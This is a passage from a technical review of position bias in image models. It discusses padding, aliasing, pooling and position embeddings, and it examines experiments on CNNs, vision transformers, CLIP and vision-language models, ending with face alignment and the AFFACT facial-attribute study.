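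This trick works without zeros, as long as there is an edge where responses can disappear. Kayhan and van Gemert counted how many times a filter covers each pixel. A 3 × 3 filter covers an interior pixel nine times. It covers a corner pixel once without padding, four times with one ring of zeros and nine times with two. By this measure, unpadded convolution treats the border most unevenly, although it gave the same output at every position in the row of ones.

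They tested the consequences with black 32 × 32 pixel images that each contained a small red block and a small green one. The network had to decide which block was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Swapped |
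|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| One ring of zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Pixels from the opposite side (circular padding) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Two rings of zeros | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 8.4% means that the network was relying on height. It could have used the order of the colours instead, which predicted the label equally well in training. A convolutional network can therefore take a location shortcut, even with global pooling. However, height alone was enough to predict the label in this experiment. In the face collection, a photograph without a face has no face position, so position only helps in combination with evidence of a face. A face model might therefore not learn the same shortcut.

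Kayhan and van Gemert also measured how far from the border the signal reaches. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each at the top left or bottom right of a black square, and added black borders of increasing width. ResNet-18, a medium-sized classifier, could still learn to tell the two places apart with a border of 128 pixels. No point in a 224 × 224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the signal can cover the whole image. When they trained only the last step, networks whose other weights came from ImageNet training could tell the places apart at greater distances than networks whose other weights were random. This suggests that training on photographs strengthens the signal.

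### Reading position from features

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained only to classify ImageNet images also encode position. They froze the network and trained a single 3 × 3 convolutional layer, without padding, to turn its feature maps into an image that brightens steadily from left to right. The target was the same for every photograph, so the layer could succeed only if the features at each location indicated how far to the right it was. They scored the output by its rank correlation with the target, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation.

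| Input to the reader | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 0.012 |
| Features of VGG-16 | 0.742 |
| Features of ResNet-152 | 0.933 |
| Features of VGG-16 after removal of its padding | 0.381 |

On plain white images, the features of the two networks scored 0.873 and 0.994, so the reader could recover position without clues from the scene. In VGG-16, the first block alone scored only 0.101 and the last block alone 0.657, which fits the mark spreading inward from layer to layer.

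The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers removed the padding from a network that had trained with it, which probably damaged its features in other ways too. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues trained a small five-layer network separately for each type of padding. The correlation was 0.406 with zeros, 0.296 with circular padding and 0.204 with none. Zeros still gave the strongest signal, but by a smaller margin. The paper's claim that a network cannot encode position without padding seems too strong, given the correlation of 0.204 without it and the unpadded network that relied on height in the red and green test.

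Two findings about extra padding also appear to conflict. Islam and colleagues found that a second ring of zeros in the reader made position easier to read, while Kayhan and van Gemert found that extra padding made the classifier's output independent of position. The results probably differ because the networks produce different kinds of output. The reader produces a value for every location, so it can use any mark near the edge directly. A classifier with global pooling keeps only one value per feature map, and with enough padding, a small object on a black background produces the same value wherever it is.

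Position information helps with some tasks. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG-16 to label every pixel with an object class, a task called segmentation, the correlation for its features rose from 0.742 to 0.982. The face model also has to output a box, so training may lead it to retain position information even if it would classify faces better without it.

The same paper reports that VGG-16 scored 23.1% on segmentation with padding and 12.3% without, and treats the drop as a sign that the task needs position. But removing the padding also shrinks the network's feature maps, which lowers their resolution. Islam and colleagues later tested this with a smaller network and pictures placed on a black background. Its segmentation score fell from 64.1% to 9.2% without padding, but recovered to 61.9% when they stretched the shrunken maps to the usual size. Nearly all of the drop in that test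 therefore came from lost resolution.

### A blind spot in a traffic-light detector

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) investigates a detector that found a small, clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down. When the researchers fed the detector an image with every pixel set to zero, its feature maps should have been uniform, but they contained lines that began at the borders and moved inward from layer to layer. Along one band near the top, these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light".

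They then took a road scene with a traffic light inside this band. The detector gave the light a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When they shifted the whole scene up or down until the light left the band, the score was high. They also scored a traffic light at one position after another, and the detector failed exactly where the band was. When they changed the padding from zeros to mirrored values from the map, the detector could find lights in the former blind spot. This result is stronger evidence than reading position from features, because it ties the failure to a particular part of the network. Retraining with mirrored padding raised AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 49.6 to 57.0.

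Part of the problem was uneven padding. If a map is 224 pixels wide, padding it with a one-pixel border of zeros makes it 226. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time takes 112 positions and covers 2 × 111 + 3 = 225 pixels, so it never reaches the zeros on the right or, for the same reason, those at the bottom. During training, the filters cover zeros only at the left and top, and their weights become lopsided. With an input of 225 pixels, the filter uses the padding on both sides. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers at this size, adding one row and one column that contained no image information, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

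They suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why other researchers could read position from features. Uneven padding could help explain the high correlation for ResNet-152, but not the one for VGG-16. They calculated that VGG-16 has no uneven padding at 224 × 224 pixels, the size Islam and colleagues used.

The blind spot was also a band rather than a ring around the image. Its shape depended on the padding and the learned weights, so it need not match the places where the training set has few objects. A face model could have such a blind spot even if its training faces were spread evenly over the frame.

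### The final layers

Some networks, such as VGG, flatten the last feature map into one long list and feed it to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every feature at every place. Suppose that one feature responds to faces, and call its value in cell p of the 7 × 7 map h(p). The score for "face" is then

score = w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(49)·h(49) + constant

Training changes each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. If h(p) is zero in every training image, the loss never changes w(p), which stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. A face in that cell then adds almost nothing to the score, even if the earlier layers detect it perfectly.

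In the face example, the middle third of the frame in each direction corresponds roughly to the nine central cells. If each face activates only the cell at its centre, the 9,800 centred faces give these cells about 1,090 examples each, while the 200 off-centre faces give the other 40 cells about five each. A worse problem could arise if photographs without a face show something slightly face-like near the edge, such as a clock or a lampshade. Training would then lower the weights there, and the layer would learn to treat a face-like response at the edge as evidence against a face.

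ResNet and many later networks use global average pooling instead. The formula becomes

score = w·(average of all h(p)) + constant

There is now only one weight, so training on centred faces also trains the weight used for a face in the corner. This solves the problem only if the earlier layers respond equally well to a face in either place, which stride and padding can prevent.

Predicting the bounding box is harder because averaging discards location, so a network that calculates the box from the average must rely on position information from padding or a similar source. Many detectors avoid this by making a prediction at every cell of the feature map, with the same weights each time, and measuring the box relative to that cell. The traffic-light detector works this way, and it still had a blind spot even though its final layers had no separate weights for different places.

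### Vision transformers

Many newer vision models are transformers, which have no sliding filters in their main layers. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide. It multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same weights to get a list of numbers called a token. Attention, the main operation, then updates each token with a weighted mix of all the others, giving more weight to the ones that match it well.

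The patch grid amounts to a filter with a stride of 16, so a transformer subsamples heavily in its first step. If the image moves by exactly 16 pixels, each patch's contents move to the next patch. After any smaller shift, the grid divides the face along different lines, which changes the tokens themselves. Only one shift in 256 is a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions.

Attention ignores the order of the tokens. Shuffling the patches would only shuffle its outputs, so the model could not distinguish an ordinary face from one with its patches rearranged. Designers therefore add a position embedding to each token, a list of numbers that differs for each place in the grid and that the model often learns in training. This makes position a deliberate part of the input, whereas it enters a convolutional network as a side effect.

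Here is a simplified version of how it can affect the answer. Suppose that the model uses a query q to decide how much weight each patch gets, and that a patch has content c and position embedding p. The match is

q · (c + p) = q·c + q·p

The first term depends on what is in the patch, and the second depends only on where the patch is. Attention turns each match into a weight by raising e to the power of the match, then dividing by the sum of these values over all patches. If a face fills one patch with a match of 5 and the other 195 patches have a match of 0, the face gets 43% of the weight. If the position term lowers the match by 2 in a corner, the same face gets only 9% there.

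These numbers are invented, and training may not produce such a term. Every photograph has corners, so the position embeddings for corners do get trained, but in a collection of portraits they are trained with walls and curtains and almost never with faces. Because the model adds content and position, what it learns about a face in the middle may still work in a corner. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can respond to particular combinations of content and position.

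Other transformers use relative position, so the match between two patches depends on how far apart they are instead of where each one is in the frame. These distances stay the same when the whole image moves by one patch. Using relative position removes one direct source of position information, but the patch grid and the edges of the image can still provide it.

### From a position signal to a missed face

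If position can be extracted from a network's features, the network's final layers could use it, but they may ignore it. Even a network that uses position may miss the living-room faces because of their appearance. Separating the effects of position and appearance requires moving the same face around the frame and leaving everything else unchanged.

The pattern of failures would also help identify the mechanism. With aliasing, the score should rise and fall as the face moves, repeating at the spacing of the grid. Padding effects should depend on the distance to particular edges and change when the padding does. If untrained weights in a fully connected layer are responsible, detection should fail wherever the training set had no faces, even away from the edges. A network may have several of these problems at once, so the patterns could overlap.

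## Experiments that place objects at chosen positions

To separate position from appearance, a researcher can paste the same object into the same background twice, once in the middle and once near the edge, and compare the model's outputs. Over many objects and backgrounds,

effect of position = (share correct in the middle) − (share correct near the edge)

If a model recognises 80 of 100 faces when they are pasted in the middle of an image and 65 of the same faces when they are pasted near the edge, it has a position effect of 15 percentage points.

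Some researchers choose where objects appear in both the training and test images. Because they keep the rest of the training the same, they can show that training on centred objects lowers accuracy near the edge. Others take a finished model and vary object positions only in the test images. This works even for models that are too expensive to retrain, but it doesn't show what causes the dependence on position.

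### Digits on photographs

Szabó and Horváth pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs and trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to mark and identify each digit. The task was easy because the digits were always at maximum brightness and lay entirely inside the 168 × 128 pixel image. Five networks trained on digits in the central 30% of the width and height (9% of the area), and five others trained on digits outside the central 70%.

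| Position of the training digits | Loss on central digits | Loss on edge digits |
|---|---|---|
| Central 30% | 0.00041 | 6.97 |
| Outside the central 70% | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |

On average, moving the digits to the untrained region multiplied the loss by about 16,000 for the centre-trained networks and by 1.9 for the edge-trained ones.

The factor of 16,000 overstates the change in accuracy. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so a central loss of 0.00041 means a probability of 99.96%. If the loss rose a thousandfold to 0.41, the probability would still be 66% and the answer would still be right. The ratio is so large mainly because the central loss is almost zero. If the central loss were 0.01, a probability of 99%, the same edge loss would give a ratio of about 700.

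The edge loss of 6.97 shows a serious failure. A network that spread its probability evenly over ten digits and the background would have a loss of 2.4, so the centre-trained networks must have been confidently wrong on many pixels. The paper gives no accuracies for this experiment, so the average loss could mean that every prediction was wrong, or that half had a loss of about 14 and the rest were perfect.

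Szabó and Horváth suspect that zero padding causes the asymmetry. A network trained only on central digits never has to recognise a digit among features that the padding has altered, but one trained on edge digits does. Central digits are then no harder for the edge-trained network than edge digits, because the padding affects them less. Another possible reason is that the edge digits covered 51% of the available positions and the central digits only 9%.

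A control experiment supports padding as the cause. Szabó and Horváth trained the same kind of network with circular padding instead of zero padding. Even when the training digits appeared only in the central 10%, the loss was 0.0017 in the outermost band and 0.0006 in the middle. This is close to the theoretical prediction, since a network with circular padding has no border that could affect its output.

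They also varied the training region in ten steps, from the whole image down to the central 10%, and measured the loss in ten bands from the middle outwards. With zero padding, the loss of networks trained without digits near the edge rose steeply from the band 50% to 60% of the way out, even though digits there were far from the border. This is consistent with padding effects spreading inward from layer to layer. Networks trained on the central 80% still had a higher loss in the outermost band.

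Szabó and Horváth consider such limits realistic for popular datasets, but objects do appear near the edge in those datasets, though rarely. In the hypothetical face collection, 2% of the faces are off-centre, and the digit experiment did not test whether so few examples would be enough.

### Learning invariance from other data

Developers often start from a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. That network could have learned from other objects to ignore position before it is trained on centred faces. Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested this idea in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*. They trained networks to classify images shrunk to 50 × 50 pixels and placed halfway up the left edge of a black 224 × 224 pixel canvas. Then they tested the networks on the same images all over the canvas, so that only the position was new. They used five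 image datasets with ten classes each, ranging from handwritten digits to rendered 3D objects.

Of the standard networks that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the sets. VGG-16 and AlexNet scored no better than chance. Every network did better when it started from ImageNet weights. In another test with 26 handwritten letters, where chance is 3.8%, VGG-16 scored 5% from random weights and 84% from ImageNet weights.

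Accuracy also depended on the architecture. Starting from random weights, VGG-16 scored 98% when the researchers added global average pooling. ResNet-50 has this kind of pooling by default but did poorly, and its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas. The regular pattern suggests that the strides caused the errors, although the researchers could not fully explain the difference between the two networks.

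Training on ImageNet teaches a network to ignore position, even though most ImageNet objects are centred. Biscione and Bowers suspected that random cropping during training had moved the objects around the frame. They therefore trained networks on simple images scattered over the canvas, then on a new set shown at one place. After training on scattered letters and then on digits at one place, VGG-16 recognised 97% of digits across the canvas. Scattering is therefore sometimes enough, but this doesn't prove that cropping helped in ImageNet. Networks also did worse when the second set was harder than the first.

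Further training can destroy the invariance. Networks that had scored at least 95% on scattered 3D objects trained again on the same objects at one place, and their score on the scattered objects fell to 80%. To find out whether the features had changed, the researchers computed

invariance = (T − U) / (1 − U)

T is the average similarity between the features of one object at two positions, and U is the similarity between the features of different objects. The score is 1 if moving an object leaves its features unchanged, and 0 if moving it changes them as much as swapping it for another object. U has to be subtracted because some untrained networks produce nearly the same features for every image. The score was usually below 0.2 before training, and averaged 0.83 on unfamiliar kinds of object after training on images with objects at scattered positions. It fell again after further training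 with objects at a single position. A developer who retrains all of an ImageNet network on centred portraits could lose invariance in the same way.

A network can fail to recognise an object at a new position even if its training images contained other objects there. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG-16 on two letters in each. The network recognised the letters only in their own areas, and after training on new digits at one place, it did not recognise them elsewhere. In another experiment, they left the top right quarter of the canvas empty during training, and the network recognised some of the letters they later placed there. When that quarter had contained only the letters T to Z during training, the network failed to recognise A to S there. Filling an area with other classes during training can thus be worse than leaving it empty, presumably because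 position then helps to predict the label.

The researchers conclude that every class has to appear at every position in the training images. They base this on VGG-16, whose final layers have separate weights for each position, so networks with global pooling may need less coverage.

### Position compared with size and background

The remaining experiments mostly test finished models. Fatima and colleagues began by measuring how centred and how large the objects in each ImageNet class are. With x and y as the object's centre, in fractions of the image's width and height, their scores are

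centre score = average of [1 − the larger of |x − ½| and |y − ½|]

size score = average of (box area / image area)

An object whose centre is at x = 0.7 and y = 0.6 has a centre score of 0.8. Most classes have high centre scores, and the objects' boxes fill about half of the image on average. "Toyshop" has the highest centre and size scores, "volleyball" has the lowest centre score, and "balance beam" has the lowest size score.

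The two scores are related because a large box has little room to move. A square box that fills half of the image and lies inside it has a centre score of at least 0.85. Part of ImageNet's centre bias therefore comes from the size of its objects.

To separate the effects, Fatima and colleagues built a test called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut out the contents of each object's box and used an image-generation program to fill the hole with plausible background. They then pasted the object onto its own background or one from another class, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The object covered 1/16, 9/64 or 1/4 of the 224 × 224 pixel image.

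The table shows accuracy in percent for an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained with strong data augmentation, and a vision transformer (ViT) that learned from 400 million image–text pairs before training on ImageNet. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, they score 76.1%, 80.3% and 81.9%.

| Model | Object side | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
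|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56 px | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| | 84 px | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| | 112 px | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Augmented ResNet-50 | 56 px | 49.1 | 38.5 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| | 84 px | 65.7 | 58.5 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| | 112 px | 72.9 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 36.4 |
| ViT | 56 px | 44.8 | 39.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| | 84 px | 63.7 | 58.8 | 28.6 | 25.5 |
| | 112 px | 71.3 | 70.5 | 46.4 | 47.9 |

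Size and background mattered more than position. For the ordinary ResNet-50, moving a small object from the centre to the corner of its own background lowered the score by 6 points. Replacing the background lowered it by 30 points, and shrinking a centred object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered it by 27. Position mattered least for large objects. Similarly, Szabó and Horváth found that a pretrained detector became less confident about small objects near the edge, but not about objects that filled more than a quarter of the image.

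Moving the small object lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's score by a similar proportion on both kinds of background. The network lost 19% of its correct answers on random backgrounds and 16% on the object's own background. The drop on random backgrounds was smaller in absolute terms, at 1.7 points, because the score there was only 8.7% before the move.

The augmented network did better than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures and on objects with their own background. On random backgrounds, it was less accurate than the ordinary network for objects in the corner, at all three sizes. It recognised 4.5% of small objects there, compared with 7.0% for the ordinary network, and got two thirds fewer of them right in the corner than in the centre.

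Fatima and colleagues suggest that standard augmentation may strengthen a network's reliance on the background. CutMix, part of the training recipe, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label between them by area. A rectangle covering 1/16 of the image gets 1/16 of the label, so the network learns to answer mostly with the class of the background. This may contribute to the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rose for small objects in the centre.

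Other networks were more sensitive to position. Hiera, a transformer trained partly by reconstructing hidden parts of images, scored 49% on small objects in the centre of their own background and 34% in the corner. A harder version of the test placed dogs and other easily recognised animals on backgrounds, such as a volleyball court, that strongly suggest another class. A ResNet-50 recognised 6.4% of the small animals in the centre and none in the corner.

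Many of the pasted objects were recognisable despite these low scores. After Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from every group, it recognised about 54% of small objects on random backgrounds in either place. The model may have improved partly by learning that the object always lies inside a pasted rectangle. All the off-centre tests used the same corner, so they cannot show how accuracy changes across the frame.

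### Small shifts and aerial photographs

Objects in aerial photographs lie all over the frame, because nobody composes the picture around them. If centre bias made detectors sensitive to small shifts, detectors trained on such images should be more stable. Manfredi and Wang tested this with DOTA, a set of 2,806 large aerial images with about 188,000 labelled objects. They retrained the three detectors from their one-pixel test on these images and again measured the gap, which is the difference in AP between the best and worst choice of one-pixel shifts.

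| Detector | Gap on everyday photographs (COCO) | Gap on aerial images (DOTA) |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 8.1 | 5.8 |

The gap shrank for every detector, but only CenterNet improved much. Manfredi and Wang conclude that centre bias is not a major cause of sensitivity to small shifts, which fits the aliasing explanation. The result is little evidence about large displacements, because a one-pixel shift doesn't move an object from the centre to the edge.

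Manfredi and Wang also tried larger shifts with RetinaNet, on 100 COCO photographs. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, the AP ranged from 53.6 to 75.1, compared with 64.2 for the unshifted images. This gap of 21.5 points is more than three times the one-pixel gap on the same photographs. However, the search covered 256 positions per photograph instead of four, which would widen the gap between the best and worst scores even if a 15-pixel shift did no more harm than a one-pixel shift.

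### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from pairs of images and captions. It turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the image and text belong together. It classifies an image by choosing the most similar of several candidate texts. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a CLIP-type network as their image encoder and pass its output to a language model.

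Chew and colleagues tested 17 CLIP-type models on 418 photographs from the What'sUp dataset. Each photograph shows a household object on, under or beside a table or chair. The model must choose among texts that name the object, the furniture, both, or something else, and the text naming both is always correct. Objects on the furniture are usually near the centre of the photograph, while those under or beside it are further out. Every model scored 17.5 to 56 points lower on the off-centre objects.

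These photographs differ in more than position. An object under a table may be in shadow, and captions on the internet probably mention things on tables more often than things under them. The researchers therefore built a second test, GRID, by pasting small pictures from standard datasets onto textured backgrounds. They put each picture, at the same size, in the central cell of a 7 × 7 grid and in a random cell of the outer ring. The GRID scores below are for the smallest objects.

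| Model | What'sUp, centre | What'sUp, off-centre | GRID, centre | GRID, outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller | 62.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| OpenAI CLIP, larger | 94.2 | 76.7 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 65.7 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 87.6 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 31.4 |

The smaller OpenCLIP model had a gap of 55 points on What'sUp but only 2 on GRID, so position probably doesn't explain most of the What'sUp gap. The GRID gaps are small partly because the scores are low. If the smaller OpenCLIP model chose among the ten classes that the researchers sampled from each dataset, guessing would score 10%, and the 2-point gap would be almost 30% of the model's lead over guessing.

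Larger models do not always have a smaller gap. On What'sUp, the gap was smaller for the larger versions of OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP, but it grew from 42.5 to 53.5 points for EVA02 and from 28.1 to 49.1 for SuperCLIP. By contrast, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) found in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks became less sensitive to an object's location as the networks and their training sets grew.

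In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) extended this work to transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects covering 20% of the image at 441 positions and expressed accuracy at each position as a share of the model's best. Transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet scores, possibly because transformers have no zero padding. CLIP was slightly less sensitive to location than a ResNet-50 that scored over 10 points higher on ImageNet.

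The researchers also looked for a pattern that repeated at the spacing of the transformers' patches and found none. Aliasing could still affect individual objects, because averaging over many objects would hide shifts that help one and harm another.

In SI-Score, objects near the edge were partly outside the frame, and in the corners only about a quarter of an object might be visible. Some of the drop in accuracy near the edges therefore comes from missing pixels. The comparison between models is still fair because they all received the same images.

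Position also affects vision-language models, but the effect depends on the model and the question, and the centre is not always the best place. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed a single coloured shape in each cell of a 9 × 9 grid and asked about its properties. For questions about shape, LLaVA-NeXT 13B scored 83% and 90% in the two top corners and 100% in nearly all of the lower cells. For questions about whether the surface was matte or glossy, it reached 81% near the centre but fell to 45% towards the corners, below the 50% expected from guessing.

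Molmo, another model in the study, named the shape almost perfectly at every position except the top right corner. Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT both use a CLIP image encoder, but Molmo's developers continued training the encoder together with the rest of the model. A vision-language model can therefore use a CLIP encoder without showing a strong position effect, at least on an easy question.

In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine photographs in a 3 × 3 grid and asked whether any of them matched a caption. They moved the matching photograph through all nine cells and repeated this for 10,000 captions.

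| Model | Accuracy with the match in the centre | Lowest of the nine cells | Highest of the nine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 91.6 | 86.8 | 91.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 65.9 | 65.9 | 77.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 81.8 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 71.8 | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.7 | 80.0 | 84.2 |

The centre was the best cell for one model and the worst or joint worst for two others. As the paper describes the test, every grid contains a match, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The overall scores therefore mean little, but the differences between cells still show an effect of position. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL generally varied less between cells than the 7-billion version but were less accurate on average.

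The two research groups disagree about where the effect arises. Chew and colleagues attribute it to the CLIP encoder's class token, an extra token that summarises information from all the image patches. In the final layer, this token attended mostly to the middle, while the other tokens also attended to objects further out. Zhu and colleagues pasted one picture at nine places on a white background and found that the encoder's features matched the caption equally well each time. They attribute the effect to the language model, in which each image token can use information only from earlier tokens.

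Both could be right, because vision-language models typically receive the patch tokens as well as the summary. A white background also contains nothing that competes with the picture. But the class token may not explain the GRID result. When Chew and colleagues forced the class token to rely on the patches, accuracy on off-centre objects in What'sUp rose by an average of 9 points across four models, but the average gap on GRID stayed at 3.4 points.

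Some dependence on position remains even after training on hundreds of millions of images. In the tests that keep size constant, the effect is often a few points, though LLaVA's accuracy varied by 12 points between cells in one test and 36 in another. The largest model in these studies has 72 billion parameters and dates from 2025, so the results do not show how the leading commercial models of 2026 behave.

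### How pasting changes the test

Pasted objects also change the image statistics, because ordinary photographs rarely contain rectangles with sharp edges, black surroundings or objects in impossible places. If pasting lowers the scores equally in the centre and at the edge, subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect, but the effect may not be equal. In Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, the artificially filled hole is usually near the middle. A centred object covers much of it, but an object in the corner leaves it exposed, so some of the drop in score in the corner could come from the filling.

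How the object is cut out also matters. Fatima and colleagues repeated their test with objects cut along an automatically drawn outline instead of a box. For small centred objects on their own background, this lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 46% to 29%. That 17-point drop is larger than the 9 points lost by moving the object to the corner in the box version. The researchers attribute it to inaccurate outlines of thin objects such as insects. A box also keeps a strip of the object's original surroundings, which may help the network recognise it.

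Yung and colleagues defend pasting on the grounds that other researchers have trained excellent segmentation models on pasted images. This shows that pasted images are useful for training, but not that a model trained on ordinary photographs ignores the artefacts. Their other precautions are more convincing. They averaged over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and compared models with each other instead of relying on absolute scores.

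A black canvas causes fewer problems if the network also trains on it, as in Biscione and Bowers's experiments. But the canvas may still exaggerate the effect of position, because VGG-16's final weights for the black areas may get no training. Photographs would give these weights some training because they contain something almost everywhere.

Shifting the whole photograph moves the object without cutting it out, but it creates a seam if the part that leaves on one side returns on the other. Szabó and Horváth used such shifts to bring objects to the edge, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers then scored below 10%. They argue that the seam did not cause the low scores, because small shifts also created one but changed the results only slightly. However, a small shift leaves the seam near the border, while moving a small object from the centre to the edge puts the seam near the middle of the image.

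The better scores of networks with circular padding don't settle the question either. Circular padding joins the opposite sides of every training image, so these networks were trained with the seam. The digit experiment avoids this problem because the researchers pasted the digits directly at their new positions.

The developer of the face model could measure the effect of pasting by cutting out a face and pasting it back in the same place. Any change in the score would come from pasting alone. She could also avoid pasting by cropping several windows from a large photograph, so that the same face is in the middle of one and near the edge of another. The face would keep its real surroundings, with no seam, and only the scenery farther from it would change.

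## Face models trained on centred faces

Face datasets are often more uniform than other image collections because software has moved every face to the same position in the image. Several studies have measured how models trained on such data perform on faces that are slightly displaced, turned or badly cropped. These studies come close to testing the hypothetical face model, but none tests it directly.

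### How software aligns a face

Günther, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *AFFACT*, describe a typical procedure. It starts from four marked points on each face, the two eyes and the two corners of the mouth. The software finds the midpoint between the eyes, (x, y), and the midpoint between the mouth corners. The distance d between these midpoints sets the size of a square box:

width = height = 5.5 × d

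left = x − 0.5 × width, right = x + 0.5 × width

top = y − 0.45 × height, bottom = y + 0.55 × height

The tilt of the head is the angle of the line through the eyes:

angle = arctan(vertical distance between the eyes / horizontal distance between the eyes)

The software rotates the image by this angle so that the eyes are level, cuts out the box and scales it to 224 × 224 pixels.

Suppose the eyes are at (400, 300) and (480, 300) in a large photograph, and the mouth corners are at (410, 380) and (470, 380). The midpoints are (440, 300) and (440, 380), so d is 80 and the box measures 440 × 440 pixels. It runs from 220 to 660 horizontally and from 102 to 542 vertically. After scaling, the midpoint between the eyes is at (112, 101) and the middle of the mouth is at (112, 142). A face half as large in the corner of another photograph would have the same coordinates after scaling.

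Alignment removes variation in horizontal position, vertical position, size and tilt. Expression, lighting, hair, background and the direction the head is turned still vary. The crop box is large enough to include the hair and often the collar.

Eye positions in aligned faces vary slightly, because people and programs disagree about where an eye is. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) reports a standard deviation of about 1.4 pixels in each direction for eye positions marked by hand, and 1.8 pixels for an automatic eye detector. The automatic marks also had a systematic offset, perhaps because the program used a different definition of the eye's centre. The aligned faces used to train a model therefore vary in position by only a pixel or two.

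Alignment works badly for heads in profile. *GIF* (2020) presents a program that generates faces with a chosen pose. It explains that placing the eyes of a profile face at fixed pixels enlarges the face so much that parts of it fall outside the image. The generated pictures then look unrealistic.

Some faces are never aligned because the detector misses them. In *Baseline CNN structure analysis for facial expression recognition* (2016), the face detector from dlib, a free software library, succeeded on only 60.7% of KDEF, a collection that shows faces from five angles. The paper attributes this partly to training on nearly frontal faces, which is plausible, though the pictures also differed in other ways. A developer who aligned KDEF with this detector and discarded the failures would lose 39% of the collection, including many of the turned heads.

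### Facial attributes without alignment

Günther and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 pictures of about 10,000 celebrities. Each picture has labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling", "bangs" or "wearing hat". They started from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and trained one version on aligned faces without data augmentation. They trained another version, the AFFACT network, on randomly altered copies of the same faces.

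The software shifted, scaled and rotated each copy by random amounts drawn from bell curves, with standard deviations of 5% of the box width for the shift, 10% for the scale and 20 degrees for the rotation. It also blurred the copies by random amounts and mirrored half of them.

Both networks were tested on about 20,000 pictures of people who did not appear in the training set. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over all 40 attributes and for "smiling" alone.

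| Test images | All attributes, aligned training | All attributes, AFFACT | Smiling, aligned training | Smiling, AFFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with hand-marked points | 8.16 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 7.04 |
| Average over ten crops | 10.17 | 8.26 | 13.54 | 6.65 |
| Aligned with automatically found points | 9.07 | 8.47 | 9.91 | 7.22 |
| Cropped with a face detector's box | 9.57 | 8.55 | 11.79 | 7.22 |

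Averaging over ten crops usually improves a network's accuracy, but it made the network trained on aligned pictures less accurate. The researchers enlarged each aligned picture to 256 × 256 pixels, cut 224 × 224 pixel squares from the middle and the four corners, added mirrored versions, and averaged the network's ten outputs. This raised the error by 2 points overall and doubled it for "smiling". Errors for "wearing hat" hardly changed, at 0.82% and 0.85%. An attribute that depends on the exact shape of the mouth seems to suffer more than one visible across a large part of the picture.

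All ten crops make the face 14% larger than in the aligned picture, and the corner crops also move it by 16 pixels horizontally and vertically compared with the middle crop. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. The error also rose, by an amount the researchers do not report, when they enlarged the pictures to only 225 × 225 pixels, which shifts the crops by at most one pixel and barely changes the size of the face. Aliasing could explain this sensitivity to small changes.

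The last row of the table is closest to ordinary use, because a detector found the faces and nobody corrected their tilt. Even after the researchers enlarged the detector's boxes to match the training crops, about 22% overlapped the reference box by less than half. If overlap here means IoU, it drops to half when a box of the right size is shifted sideways by a third of its width, or when a correctly centred box has sides 29% too short. The 22% therefore includes an unknown mix of position and size errors.

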